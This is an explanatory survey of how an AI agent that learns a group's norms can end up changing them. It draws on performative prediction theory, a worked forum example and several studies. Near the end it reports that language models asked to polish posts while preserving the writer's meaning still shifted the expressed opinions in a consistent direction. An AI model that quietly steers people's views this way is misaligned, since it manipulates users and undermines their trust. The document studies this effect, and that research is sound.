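# Feedback loops when an AI agent changes the group norms it learns from its users

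## How does an agent come to learn from norms it has changed?

An agent here is an AI system that interacts with a group's members and adjusts its behaviour to what it learns about them. It has to find out what the group will tolerate. An assistant in an online forum or a robot in a care home learns the group's unwritten rules from what members do and say, how they rate its answers and what they complain about.

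Group members also learn from the agent. Some of them use its advice and summaries to work out what the group accepts, and adjust accordingly. When the agent next observes the group, part of what it sees is the effect of its own earlier output. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop in recommender systems, the programs that pick videos or products for users. Users' choices supply the training data, the trained system influences their later choices, and those choices feed the next round of training. Norms are easier to influence than tastes because they consist largely of beliefs about other people, and an agent that serves a group constantly tells its members about other people.

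### The layers of a norm

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, in which people follow social norms conditionally. A person conforms because she believes that others will conform (her *empirical expectation*) and that others think people ought to conform (her *normative expectation*). These expectations are distinct from her own opinion of the practice and from what the members actually do.

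These layers often differ. In interviews that Dawes published in 1972, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A common behaviour may also not be a norm. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do it whatever their neighbours did. A norm can also exist where few people are seen following it. In Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. An observer counting acts of sharing would have found few and missed the norm that explained why the hunters went alone.

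An agent can change one layer of a norm without changing the others. If it tells a landlord that most of his colleagues accept unmarried couples as tenants, it changes what he expects of them but not his own opinion, and that may be enough to change what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 1969 work by Warner and DeFleur in which discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society wanted of them, and less on what they personally thought was right.

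### How an agent reads a norm and where it keeps the result

*Norm evidence* is whatever the agent reads as a sign of the norm, and each kind bears on a different layer. Behaviour shows what members do. A stated opinion shows what a member thinks, or at least what she is willing to say in public. Ratings are harder to interpret, since a thumbs-down on the agent's answer may express dislike of the practice or only of the answer. Sanctions come closest to showing disapproval, but Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that people often sanction by silence or exclusion, which leaves the offender to guess which rule she broke. People also follow some norms without any threat of sanction, as when they comply in complete anonymity.

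*Updating* covers any way the agent revises what it takes the norm to be. The quickest way is through the context, the text a language model reads while producing an answer, which normally lasts no longer than the conversation. Stored memory carries notes from one session to the next. Retraining changes the model itself, which is slow but can reach every user at once. Wynn and colleagues note that the common practice of training on human ratings fits a model to individuals or to aggregates over individuals, and so leaves out how a group's members react to one another. The choice of storage affects the feedback loop's speed and reach, but not whether the loop exists. An agent whose weights never change can still learn from its own effects through a file of notes.

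For example, an assistant might serve a woodworking forum where some members post links to their own shops. Each week it reads recent threads and estimates what share of members find such links acceptable. When a newcomer asks whether she may post one, the assistant bases its advice on this estimate. If the estimate is high, it tells her that most members are fine with it, and if the estimate is low, it warns her that many object and suggests asking a moderator first.

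### The four links of the loop

The loop in the forum has four links.

1. **Output.** The assistant tells members, outright or by its tone, how acceptable shop links are.
2. **Change in members.** Some of them post more links or fewer, object more or less, or revise their idea of what the others think.
3. **Observation.** The assistant reads threads that these members wrote after hearing its advice.
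4. **Update.** It revises its estimate, and the new estimate shapes the next round of advice.

The loop requires all of these conditions, though the assistant can still do harm when one is missing. If the assistant keeps its estimate to itself, it can watch the forum for years without affecting it. If members ignore its advice, the assistant continues to observe a norm it hasn't influenced. If members follow the advice but the assistant works only from a survey taken before it arrived, it influences the forum but never sees evidence of that influence. Similarly, an assistant that reads every thread but never revises its estimate may push the forum steadily in one direction, but the push doesn't grow or shrink in response to its effects.

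Outsiders seldom see all four links in a deployed system. Pedreschi and colleagues write that the available data typically record what users chose but not the recommendations that came before, and that platforms don't disclose how often they retrain. They argue that to follow the loop, researchers need records from every round of what the system recommended, how users reacted and how the system then retrained.

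### Neighbouring problems

Norms also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. The woodworking forum might become more accepting of shop links because many professional joiners signed up. This is ordinary drift, and the assistant should follow it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) make the corresponding point about data in general in *Performative Prediction*, where deploying a model is only one of many reasons that data can shift. The *uninfluenced norm* is the norm that the group would hold if the agent had not acted on it. Under pure drift, the observed norm and the uninfluenced norm change together, whereas in the feedback loop they diverge. The assistant sees only the observed norm, so a rise in acceptance looks the same in its records whichever process produced it.

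Model collapse is another, separate problem, in which a model's quality declines because it trains on text that models wrote. Pedreschi and colleagues mention this risk for chatbots. It can happen without any person changing. A developer could in principle fix it by filtering out machine-written text, but that filter would do little for the forum, where the altered posts come from real members whose views have changed.

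A third related effect, which is easier to overlook, is that a system can change its own sample. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. The system sends officers to the district with the highest predicted crime, the officers discover crime there because they are looking there, and their reports go back into the system as data. This happens even though the residents' behaviour hasn't changed. Something similar could happen in the forum if the assistant learned mainly from members who consult it. Sellers might stop consulting a strict assistant, which would then hear mostly from people who dislike shop links. Its estimate of how acceptable members find the links would fall even though no one's view had changed. A real agent may well change both the group's norms and its own sample at once.

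### Forecasts that change their subject

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the underlying worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that changed the outcome. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the phenomenon its popular name, the self-fulfilling prophecy, by which he meant a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. For example, depositors who hear that a sound bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. A forecast can also become false because people act on it. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a traffic service reports that a road is empty, and drivers soon fill it.

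In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, asked whether a published forecast could come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. If ŷ is the forecast and R(ŷ) is the outcome after publication, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast comes true when ŷ = R(ŷ). At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Because the outcome always lies between 0 and 1, the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero or higher when the forecast is 0, and zero or lower when the forecast is 1. A continuous difference must therefore equal zero for some forecast in that range, and that forecast comes true after publication.

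The argument depends on continuity. If voters rally to whichever candidate is behind, so that a candidate wins 60% of the vote when the forecast gives her less than half and 40% otherwise, then no published forecast can be right.

On the forum, the result means that if members respond smoothly to the assistant's forecasts, there is at least one figure for the share who accept shop links, and there may be several, that would come true once the assistant announced it. The proof doesn't show that any of these is the share members would have reached on their own, so an assistant could be perfectly accurate and still be reporting its own effect. Norms are especially open to this because they were partly self-fulfilling before machines forecast them. People conform because they expect others to, and their conformity confirms the expectation. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into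 machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. Their counterpart to the forecast that comes true is the performatively stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged.

### How well present agents read norms

Language models predict familiar norms well. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate various acts are in various places, such as reading in church or crying on a bus. They asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating for each of 555 such combinations, and its predictions were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it was asked to predict an average while each person gave their own rating. The model also made some odd mistakes, such as predicting 2.73 for reading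 in church, on a scale from 0 to 9, when people's average rating was 6.43. The larger limitation here is that a model can learn these everyday norms from text, which mostly doesn't cover the customs of one particular forum.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn a norm that they could not have known in advance. An agent enters a simulated café as a newcomer among other agents who follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule. The 50 rules include one that requires everyone to leave by the left door and another that allows movement only on even-numbered turns. Agents can break the rule, but offenders are marked with a red X that everyone can see, and the newcomer receives a penalty equal to what it earns for completing both of its goals. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and write down what it believes the rule to be. Its memory holds the last ten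 steps and up to five older ones in which it was sanctioned. The researchers then freeze the written belief and run new episodes in which the shortest route always breaks the rule.

Claude Opus 5 finished its task without violations in 55.3% of episodes in the café, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. None of the four smaller open models got above 3.3%. The difficulty was mostly in finding the rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. People scored 88%, but that figure takes the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that the puzzles are solvable but is weak evidence of how well the average person would do.

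For the loop, the kind of evidence the agents used matters more than their scores. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that it had to keep away from agents of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 moves that broke the supposed rule and went unpunished, and it reconsidered only when it was penalised itself. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success on unfamiliar norms from 0 to 13.7%, but its beliefs still barely changed in response to others' behaviour. The belief scores call for some caution because a language model assigned them, though human checkers agreed with about 70% of a sample of its verdicts and disagreed with about 14%.

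An agent that learns this way gets most of its evidence from the consequences of its own behavior, so what it learns about a group depends on what it has tried, even if the group never changes. In NormGym the group cannot change, because Li and colleagues fixed each rule and scripted the other agents. The experiment therefore leaves out the step that would complete the loop, in which the agent's behavior changes the group's members.

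*Reading the Room* studies the problem in conversation. Wynn and colleagues had a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, answer hard exam questions alongside two agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a local custom. The 48 customs included adding a lightning-bolt emoji and writing "drendal" for "and". If the newcomer broke the custom, it got the reply "No response." When it had only a memory of past discussions to go on, its accuracy stayed below 0.3. Adding a second model to work out the custom and edit the newcomer's messages helped a good deal, but how much depended on the second model. Average compliance was 0.685 with Gemma 4 31B and around 0.35 with two weaker models.

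The researchers then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these along with the real custom, and the setups that followed the custom best also tended to copy the most habits. In one case the custom was the lightning bolt, but the inferred rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Making the habits use up limited space did not help. When Wynn and colleagues capped answers at 200 words and added habits such as opening with a sonnet, even the strongest editing model lost more than half of both its accuracy and its compliance.

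The two experiments seem to disagree, since agents ignore what others do in one and copy it wholesale in the other. Li and colleagues also added a harmless shared habit to eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, and it kept a perfect score on six of them. The two experiments probably differ in their results because they used different tasks and models. A language model can easily copy a visible feature of a text, but working out a prohibition from the fact that nobody was punished takes inference, and the models that copied were mostly weaker. Both studies come from overlapping teams at Johns Hopkins University, so an independent replication would be useful.

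For the forum assistant, indiscriminate copying is probably the more worrying fault. The assistant might notice that a few regulars always state their prices in the title, and it might then tell newcomers that the forum requires this. Any who believed it would start putting prices in their titles, and the assistant would then find real evidence for a rule it had made up.

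## Where does repeated learning settle?

An assistant that finds evidence for its own mistake will repeat the mistake with more confidence, and members will move a little further toward it. This process could continue until everyone conforms, die out, or stop somewhere in between. The outcome depends mainly on how strongly members respond to the assistant and on what guides their behavior when they don't.

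### A small lean, repeated

Suppose that 40% of the woodworking forum's members would accept shop links if the assistant had never arrived. This is the uninfluenced norm, n* = 0.40. Each week the assistant observes the share x of members who accept links and passes the figure on. Its tone is encouraging, though, so members come away with a number that is slightly too high. They hear m = x + c, where c is the lean. The share the following week is a weighted average of the uninfluenced norm and the message:

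next x = (1 − b)n* + bm

Here b is the *feedback strength*, how far the observed norm moves when the agent's output moves by one unit. This example uses made-up values of b = 0.8 and c = 0.05, where 0.8 describes members who rely heavily on the assistant. The equation tracks only the average, not how much members disagree with one another.

In the first week members hear 0.45, and the share who accept links rises from 0.40 to 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.44. The assistant observes 0.44, members hear 0.49, and the share rises to 0.472. Each increase is 80% as large as the one before, and the share settles at 0.60, a long-run shift of 0.20, or four times the lean. Setting next x equal to x gives the general result, x = n* + bc/(1 − b).

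A researcher who watched the forum for only one week would measure a shift of 0.04, a fifth of the eventual one. The long-run shift is 1/(1 − b) times the first week's, so short trials underestimate it most where influence is strongest. The same lean eventually moves the norm by 0.05 when b = 0.5 and by 0.45 when b = 0.9.

If c = 0, the share settles at 0.40 wherever it starts. If the assistant once mistakenly told members that 70% accept links, the share would rise to 0.64. The excess over 0.40 would then shrink by a fifth each week, but the loop would amplify the error if it recurred.

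The assistant's records would give its developer little reason to worry. Its first estimate, 0.40, is four points below what it observes a week later. The gap is less than half a point after ten weeks and zero at 0.60, so the assistant would appear to be getting better at reading the forum. At 0.60, it still gives members the impression that 0.65 of them accept links, but if that lean is in its tone, no log contains the 0.65 figure.

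### Retraining in general terms

Perdomo and colleagues treat such loops in general. A model has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. In the forum, θ is simply the assistant's estimate. Once a developer deploys the model, people respond and produce data with some distribution D(θ). The *distribution map* D(·) is the function that says which data a population will produce once a given model is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z, and the *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

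PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

The parameters affect both the loss and the source of the data. In ordinary machine learning they affect only the loss, because the data stay the same whichever model the developer picks.

Most developers respond by retraining on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version of this *repeated risk minimisation*. At round t, the developer deploys θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), and sets θₜ₊₁ to the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data. The assistant's estimate of 0.60 is performatively stable because this procedure returns it unchanged.

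Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between two sets of data here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.
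- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change, and so how hard a given shift in the data can pull on the best model.

If two models are a distance d apart, retraining both leaves them at most εβ/γ × d apart. When ε < γ/β, that factor is below 1, so every round brings the models closer together and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. For an assistant that minimises squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the feedback strength b, so the condition becomes b < 1. In the forum example, εβ/γ is 0.8, the factor by which the steps shrink.

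Each of these conditions is needed. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, which has no curvature, where retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Retraining can also fail to settle when people react abruptly. If the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, as in the election where voters always rally to the candidate who is behind.

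### Stable models and optimal models

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest error once its effect on the data is included. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin example to show that it can differ from the stable model. The coin's chance of heads is 1/2 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias, and the model forecasts a chance of 1/2 + θ. (A second type of coin has heads and tails swapped.) Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

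Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Without any influence, the coin would land heads 60% of the time. The stable forecast is 64.3%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.225 against 0.230, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Neither forecast recovers the 60%, so both of the theory's standard targets can be wrong for an agent that is meant to report a group's norm.

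Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. L can be large enough to make this bound useless. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available. The data are a single value z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Substituting εθ for z in the loss gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

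With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0 and lowest at the two ends. Suppose the developer starts at θ = 1, one of the two best models. The data are then z = 0.75, and the model with the lowest loss on those data is θ = 0.75. Deploying that model lowers z to 0.5625, so the next round of retraining lowers θ to 0.5625 too, and the sequence shrinks towards 0, where the risk is highest. In each round, the developer chooses the best model for the current data, but deploying it makes the next data worse. In this example, the same thing happens for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining is guaranteed to converge.

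This example shows that convergence alone is not evidence of a good result, but its loss is artificial, so it doesn't show how often results are this bad. Miller and colleagues propose that the developer estimate how the population responds to a model, then choose the model that does best given that response. In a forum, the developer would deliberately vary the advice and observe what members do. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can verify that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to verify that it is optimal, she has to know what data every other model would have produced.

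### When feedback is strong

The convergence condition holds only for models with a limited effect on people, and a video platform may well violate it. If the platform shows a video more prominently because it predicts an extra minute of watching, the added prominence could itself add more than a minute. The feedback strength is then above 1, and plain retraining diverges.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining does in such cases if some part of the outcome does not depend on the model at all. He calls this part the stable signal and writes it f*. For a video it might be quality. If the platform deploys predictions f, the average outcome is αf* + bf, where α is the strength of the signal and b again the feedback strength. Hardt also adds *regularisation*, a penalty on large predictions whose size δ the developer chooses. Its usual purpose is to keep a model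 from fitting noise, but here it holds the feedback down. Minimising squared error plus the penalty gives

next f = (αf* + bf)/(1 + δ)

This update is affine, meaning it is a constant plus a multiple of the current model. It settles at αf*/(1 + δ − b) whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so the developer can make retraining converge for any feedback strength by choosing a large enough penalty.

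Suppose that α = 0.1 and b = 1.5, so that the model's influence far outweighs quality. With no penalty, every gap grows by half each round. With δ = 1, gaps shrink by a quarter each round, and two videos of quality 6 and 4 settle at predictions of 1.2 and 0.8. These predictions rank the better video first and preserve the 3 to 2 ratio, but their size depends on the penalty. Regularisation therefore recovers the direction of the signal, meaning the relative sizes of its parts, but not its overall level. Hardt also shows that b and the missing level can be calculated from successive rounds if his equation holds exactly, which is a strong assumption for logged data.

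Even the direction of the result depends on people responding equally strongly to every prediction. If b is 1.2 for the better video and 1.6 for the worse one, the two settle at 0.75 and 1.0, which reverses their order. Hardt notes that when feedback differs from item to item, the result need not point the same way as the signal. As an alternative, he proposes rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This works under arbitrarily strong positive feedback, but it deliberately discards the level, and its basic version also assumes equally strong feedback for every item.

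Losing the level may not matter to a platform that only has to rank videos. It matters a great deal for a norm, because the right advice to a newcomer depends on whether a fifth of members accept shop links or three fifths do. Regularisation can also create a bias. Suppose the forum's assistant has no lean, b is 0.8 as before, and the assistant trains with δ = 0.2. The penalty pulls its estimate towards zero, and the estimate settles at 0.20, half the original share of 0.40. Because members listen to the assistant, the share who accept links falls from 0.40 to 0.24.

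### Members whom the agent does not reach

Few agents influence everybody. In Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, the data at round t are a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Pₜ is the part the model doesn't affect, and αₜ is its share of the whole (a different α from Hardt's). The condition for convergence loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share the unaffected part ever has. If the model never affects more than half the data, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity.

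If half the members never hear from the assistant and stay at 0.40, the feedback strength for the whole forum halves from 0.8 to 0.4, but the long-run shift falls to a sixth, from 0.20 to 0.033. This holds only if the unreached half are also not influenced by other members. Once they start to copy members who follow the assistant, it influences them indirectly.

The outside part can change, and then the stable model changes with it. Lee and Zrnic measure how much extra loss a developer accumulates compared with using the stable model at every round. In a simulation built on credit records from 30,000 people, a larger outside share reduced this extra loss when the outside part stayed fixed and increased it when the outside part was redrawn at random each round. The simulated applicants adjusted their records by a formula the researchers wrote, so the experiment illustrates the mathematics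 but is little evidence of how real people respond.

An assistant can follow the stable model closely and still be wrong about the uninfluenced norm. If professional joiners signed up and raised the forum's uninfluenced norm from 0.40 to 0.50, the original assistant, with its lean of 0.05 and everyone listening, would move from 0.60 to 0.70. Its estimate would rise by the correct 10 points but stay 20 points too high.

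### Guarantees that hold however people respond

Two recent results drop the assumption that people respond smoothly or weakly. Both rely on letting the learner choose at random among several models.

A single stable model may not exist, and finding one can be PPAD-hard when feedback is strong, meaning that it is as hard as a class of problems with no known fast general method (a result by Anagnostides and colleagues, cited in Farina and Perdomo, 2026). In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo therefore turn to *no-regret* algorithms. Over many rounds, the average loss of such an algorithm comes arbitrarily close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the algorithm's model. The guarantee therefore also holds when the data come from a population that reacts to the model. As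 a result, a developer can run a no-regret algorithm and pick at random among all the models it produced, and this mixture will be approximately stable, with the approximation improving over more rounds.

Retraining on the whole history of data qualifies when the loss has enough curvature. In the abrupt example, where plain retraining alternated between 1 and 0, a learner that averages over all past rounds approaches one half, which is also the optimal answer. Farina and Perdomo take such results to explain why common learning methods do not usually produce runaway feedback in practice.

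If the forum assistant averaged over the whole history, its estimate would move more slowly but settle at the same value. With the original lean, the estimate would be only about 0.51 after a hundred weeks, but it would still be moving toward 0.60. Hardt finds a similar slowdown for language models that train on a growing pool of real and generated text.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can predict events that react to forecasts, which Morgenstern had doubted. They can do so efficiently if the aim is *calibration*, which means that events forecast at 30% should happen 30% of the time. The guarantee can also cover many subgroups at once, and it holds however abruptly outcomes depend on the forecast. It applies even to the election for which no published forecast was right, because the forecaster can randomise between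 a figure just below one half and one just above it. Each forecast misses by about ten points, but the misses are in opposite directions, so they cancel in a test too coarse to separate 49.9% from 50.1%.

Perdomo acknowledges that calibration guarantees little. Someone who looked only at the data could conclude that a calibrated forecaster had no influence and was merely very good. Calibrated forecasts can also have the worst possible performative risk and explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the simplest case, a group believes whatever it hears. If the assistant says that each member has a 50% chance of accepting shop links, half of them accept, and the forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling members apart. A forecast of 100% would also have been perfectly calibrated, but with no error, because everyone would have accepted.

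### When the starting point moves

So far, the forum's members have given a fixed weight of 0.2 to the norm they would have held without the assistant (0.40), however long it has been talking to them. The basic theory of performative prediction makes a similar assumption. Perdomo and colleagues require that deploying a given model produce the same data whenever it happens, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that people in this setting respond to each model as if it were the first. Hardt also assumes that the stable signal is independent of the model.

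People may instead treat what they now see around them as normal. A member who has watched shop links become common could take the current share as her own starting point and adjust from there. Replacing n* with x in the forum's equation gives

next x = (1 − b)x + b(x + c) = x + bc

The share now rises by 0.04 every week, reaching 0.80 after ten weeks and 1.00 after fifteen. If the developer withdraws the assistant at week ten, the share stays at 0.80, because the equation no longer has a term that would bring it back. The norm keeps shifting even when the assistant's influence is weak. With b = 0.1, the same lean shifts the norm by half a percentage point every week if the starting point moves, compared with about half a point in total if it is fixed.

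Real groups probably fall between these extremes. Suppose members' starting point is a weighted average of the current norm, with weight k, and the uninfluenced norm, with weight 1 − k. The long-run shift is then bc/((1 − b)(1 − k)), unless the share reaches 0 or 1 first. The table shows the forum example for three values of k, with b = 0.8 and c = 0.05.

| | Fixed start (k = 0) | Halfway (k = 0.5) | Moving start (k = 1) |
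|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After 1 week | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| After 2 weeks | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| After 5 weeks | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| After 10 weeks | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| In the long run | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| One week after withdrawal at week 10 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The three forums look nearly the same for the first two weeks, and ordinary noise in the data would hide the difference for longer. Removing the assistant makes the difference clear immediately, but by then the change may already be permanent.

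Farina and Perdomo describe a model by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj in which people move only part of the way each round, so each round's data depend partly on the last: Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ). If D(θ) still contains the members' own 0.40, the forum takes longer to reach 0.60 and then stops there, so slow adjustment alone does not cause the drift. The drift appears when D(θ) contains only the assistant's message.

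A moving start also makes an assistant with no lean unsafe, because it still makes random errors. Suppose it estimates the share from a sample each week, with a typical error of three points. Old errors fade under a fixed start, and the norm varies by about four points either side of 0.40. With a moving start, each error becomes part of the next starting point, so after a hundred weeks the norm has typically moved more than twenty points in a random direction.

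The guarantees for arbitrary responses do not rule this out. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the entire history of models, and call a sequence of models stable if no fixed model would have done better on the same data. The leaning assistant's estimates meet this definition even as it moves the forum from 0.40 to 0.80. They are never more than four points behind, whereas any fixed estimate would have been far off much of the time.

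How far the starting point follows the current norm varies by group and probably depends a good deal on turnover. Newcomers bring expectations from other forums, which lowers k. They also have the most reason to ask the assistant what is allowed, which raises b.

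## What happens to disagreement within the group?

The forum's equation tracks only the average opinion, not how far members differ. Suppose each member has an opinion between 0 (ban shop links) and 1 (welcome them). An average of 0.40 could describe a forum where everyone is lukewarm, or one where two in five members fully support the links and the rest want them banned. One rule would suit the first forum, but any single rule in the second would conflict with the views of many members.

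*Homogenisation* is a fall in the spread of opinions or behaviour within a group. An agent can cause it by leaning toward one position and pulling everyone there. It can also cause it without any lean, even while accurately repeating each member's opinion back to her. How this happens depends on how members influence one another.

### Talking without agreeing

In a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their contacts' opinions. Under mild conditions everyone ends up agreeing, which is more harmony than most groups manage. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an anchor. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each person keeps returning to the opinion she started with:

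next opinion = (1 − a) × starting opinion + a × average opinion of her contacts

The parameter a measures how susceptible a person is to her peers. At a = 0 she ignores them, and at a = 1 the model becomes DeGroot's. If the starting opinions differ and at least one person has a below 1, disagreement generally persists however long people talk. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with people and real-world data that support the model.

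Suppose two people have opinions of 0.1 and 0.9, and a = 0.1 for both. After one round of talk, the first is at 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the second is at 0.82, so the gap narrows from 0.80 to 0.64. With more talk, they settle at 0.17 and 0.83, slightly further apart than after the first round, because each now hears a less extreme view from the other.

### A platform that repeats opinions back

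Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, add a platform that predicts people's opinions, influences them with its predictions and then retrains. Each period has three steps:

1. **Platform influence.** Each person's starting opinion becomes (1 − s) × her innate opinion + s × the platform's prediction for her, where s is her susceptibility to the platform.
2. **Peer influence.** People talk for some number of rounds, following the Friedkin-Johnsen model from these new starting opinions.
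3. **Retraining.** The platform observes the opinions that people now express and uses them for its next predictions.

In the simplest version, which Wu and colleagues call perfect prediction, the platform's next prediction for each person is the opinion she has just expressed, unaltered and not combined with anyone else's data.

The two-person case shows what happens even so. Let them talk for one round per period, with a = 0.1 and s = 0.5. In the first period they move to 0.18 and 0.82 as before. In the second, the first person starts halfway between her innate 0.1 and the prediction of 0.18, at 0.14, while the other starts at 0.86. Talking brings them to 0.212 and 0.788, a gap of 0.576. If the gap eventually settles at g, then the gap at the start of each period is 0.8(1 − s) + sg, and one round of talk cuts that by a fifth. Solving g = 0.8 × [0.8(1 − s) + sg] gives

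g = 0.64(1 − s)/(1 − 0.8s)

| Susceptibility to the platform | Opinions settle at | Gap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no platform) | 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 and 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 and 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 and 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The gap narrows because the prediction preserves the effect of the last conversation. Without the platform, the first person would start every period back at 0.1, but with it she starts partway toward her friend and then moves a little further. Only peer talk brings them together, so if a were 0 the gap would stay at 0.80 for any s below 1. The effect is far from proportional to s. At s = 0.1 the platform hardly matters, and most of the narrowing happens when s is above 0.5.

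Wu and colleagues prove that in networks where everyone has the same number of contacts and the same two susceptibilities, the mean opinion stays where it was and the variance falls as s rises. As s approaches 1, any connected network approaches consensus, provided everyone is somewhat susceptible to peers and somewhat stubborn. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen model alone, the same people would still disagree.

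The resulting predictions are performatively stable and match what people say, so an audit for accuracy or political lean would find nothing wrong. The loss of disagreement is reversible in this model because innate opinions never change. If the platform shut down, the two people would be 0.64 apart again after their next conversation. If they had come to regard their recent opinions as their own, as in the forum with a moving start, the gap would not reopen.

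### Whose opinion becomes the consensus

People in real groups rarely all have the same number of contacts. Suppose a moderator with an opinion of 0.9 talks to four members who all hold 0.1 and don't talk to one another. The mean opinion is 0.26. The moderator hears only 0.1 and the members hear only 0.9, so with a = 0.1 both sides move exactly as the two people did. At s = 0.9 the moderator settles at 0.61 and the members at 0.39, which raises the mean to 0.43, compared with 0.31 from talk alone. In the limit everyone agrees on 0.50, and the moderator has as much influence as the four members together. An unbiased platform can therefore move a group's average if some members have many more contacts than others.

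*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with an AI that trains on a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and gives everyone the same output. The paper builds on DeGroot's model, so everyone eventually agrees, and it measures how far that consensus lies from the simple average of people's initial beliefs. It treats this average as the best estimate of an unknown fact. For a norm, the average corresponds to giving every member an equal say.

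The model has a majority and a minority, and members of each group talk mostly to one another. A majority twice as large as the minority should have two thirds of the influence, but without AI its share rises toward four fifths as the groups separate, because its members have more contacts. If an AI's training data give the majority more than four fifths of the weight, the AI makes the consensus worse than it would be without AI, and the harm grows as the groups separate. Giving the minority extra weight doesn't reliably correct this. When people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight helps at moderate levels of separation, but it overcorrects in well-mixed groups and also fails in very divided ones.

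An AI that favours one side moves the group's average opinion more directly. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models to polish or draft posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning, and the models still shifted the opinions expressed on most topics in a consistent direction. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts on feminism more favourable and posts on atheism less favourable. The researchers then placed such an AI between the members of a Friedkin-Johnsen network, where it acts like an "invisible neighbor" whose fixed opinion reaches everyone.

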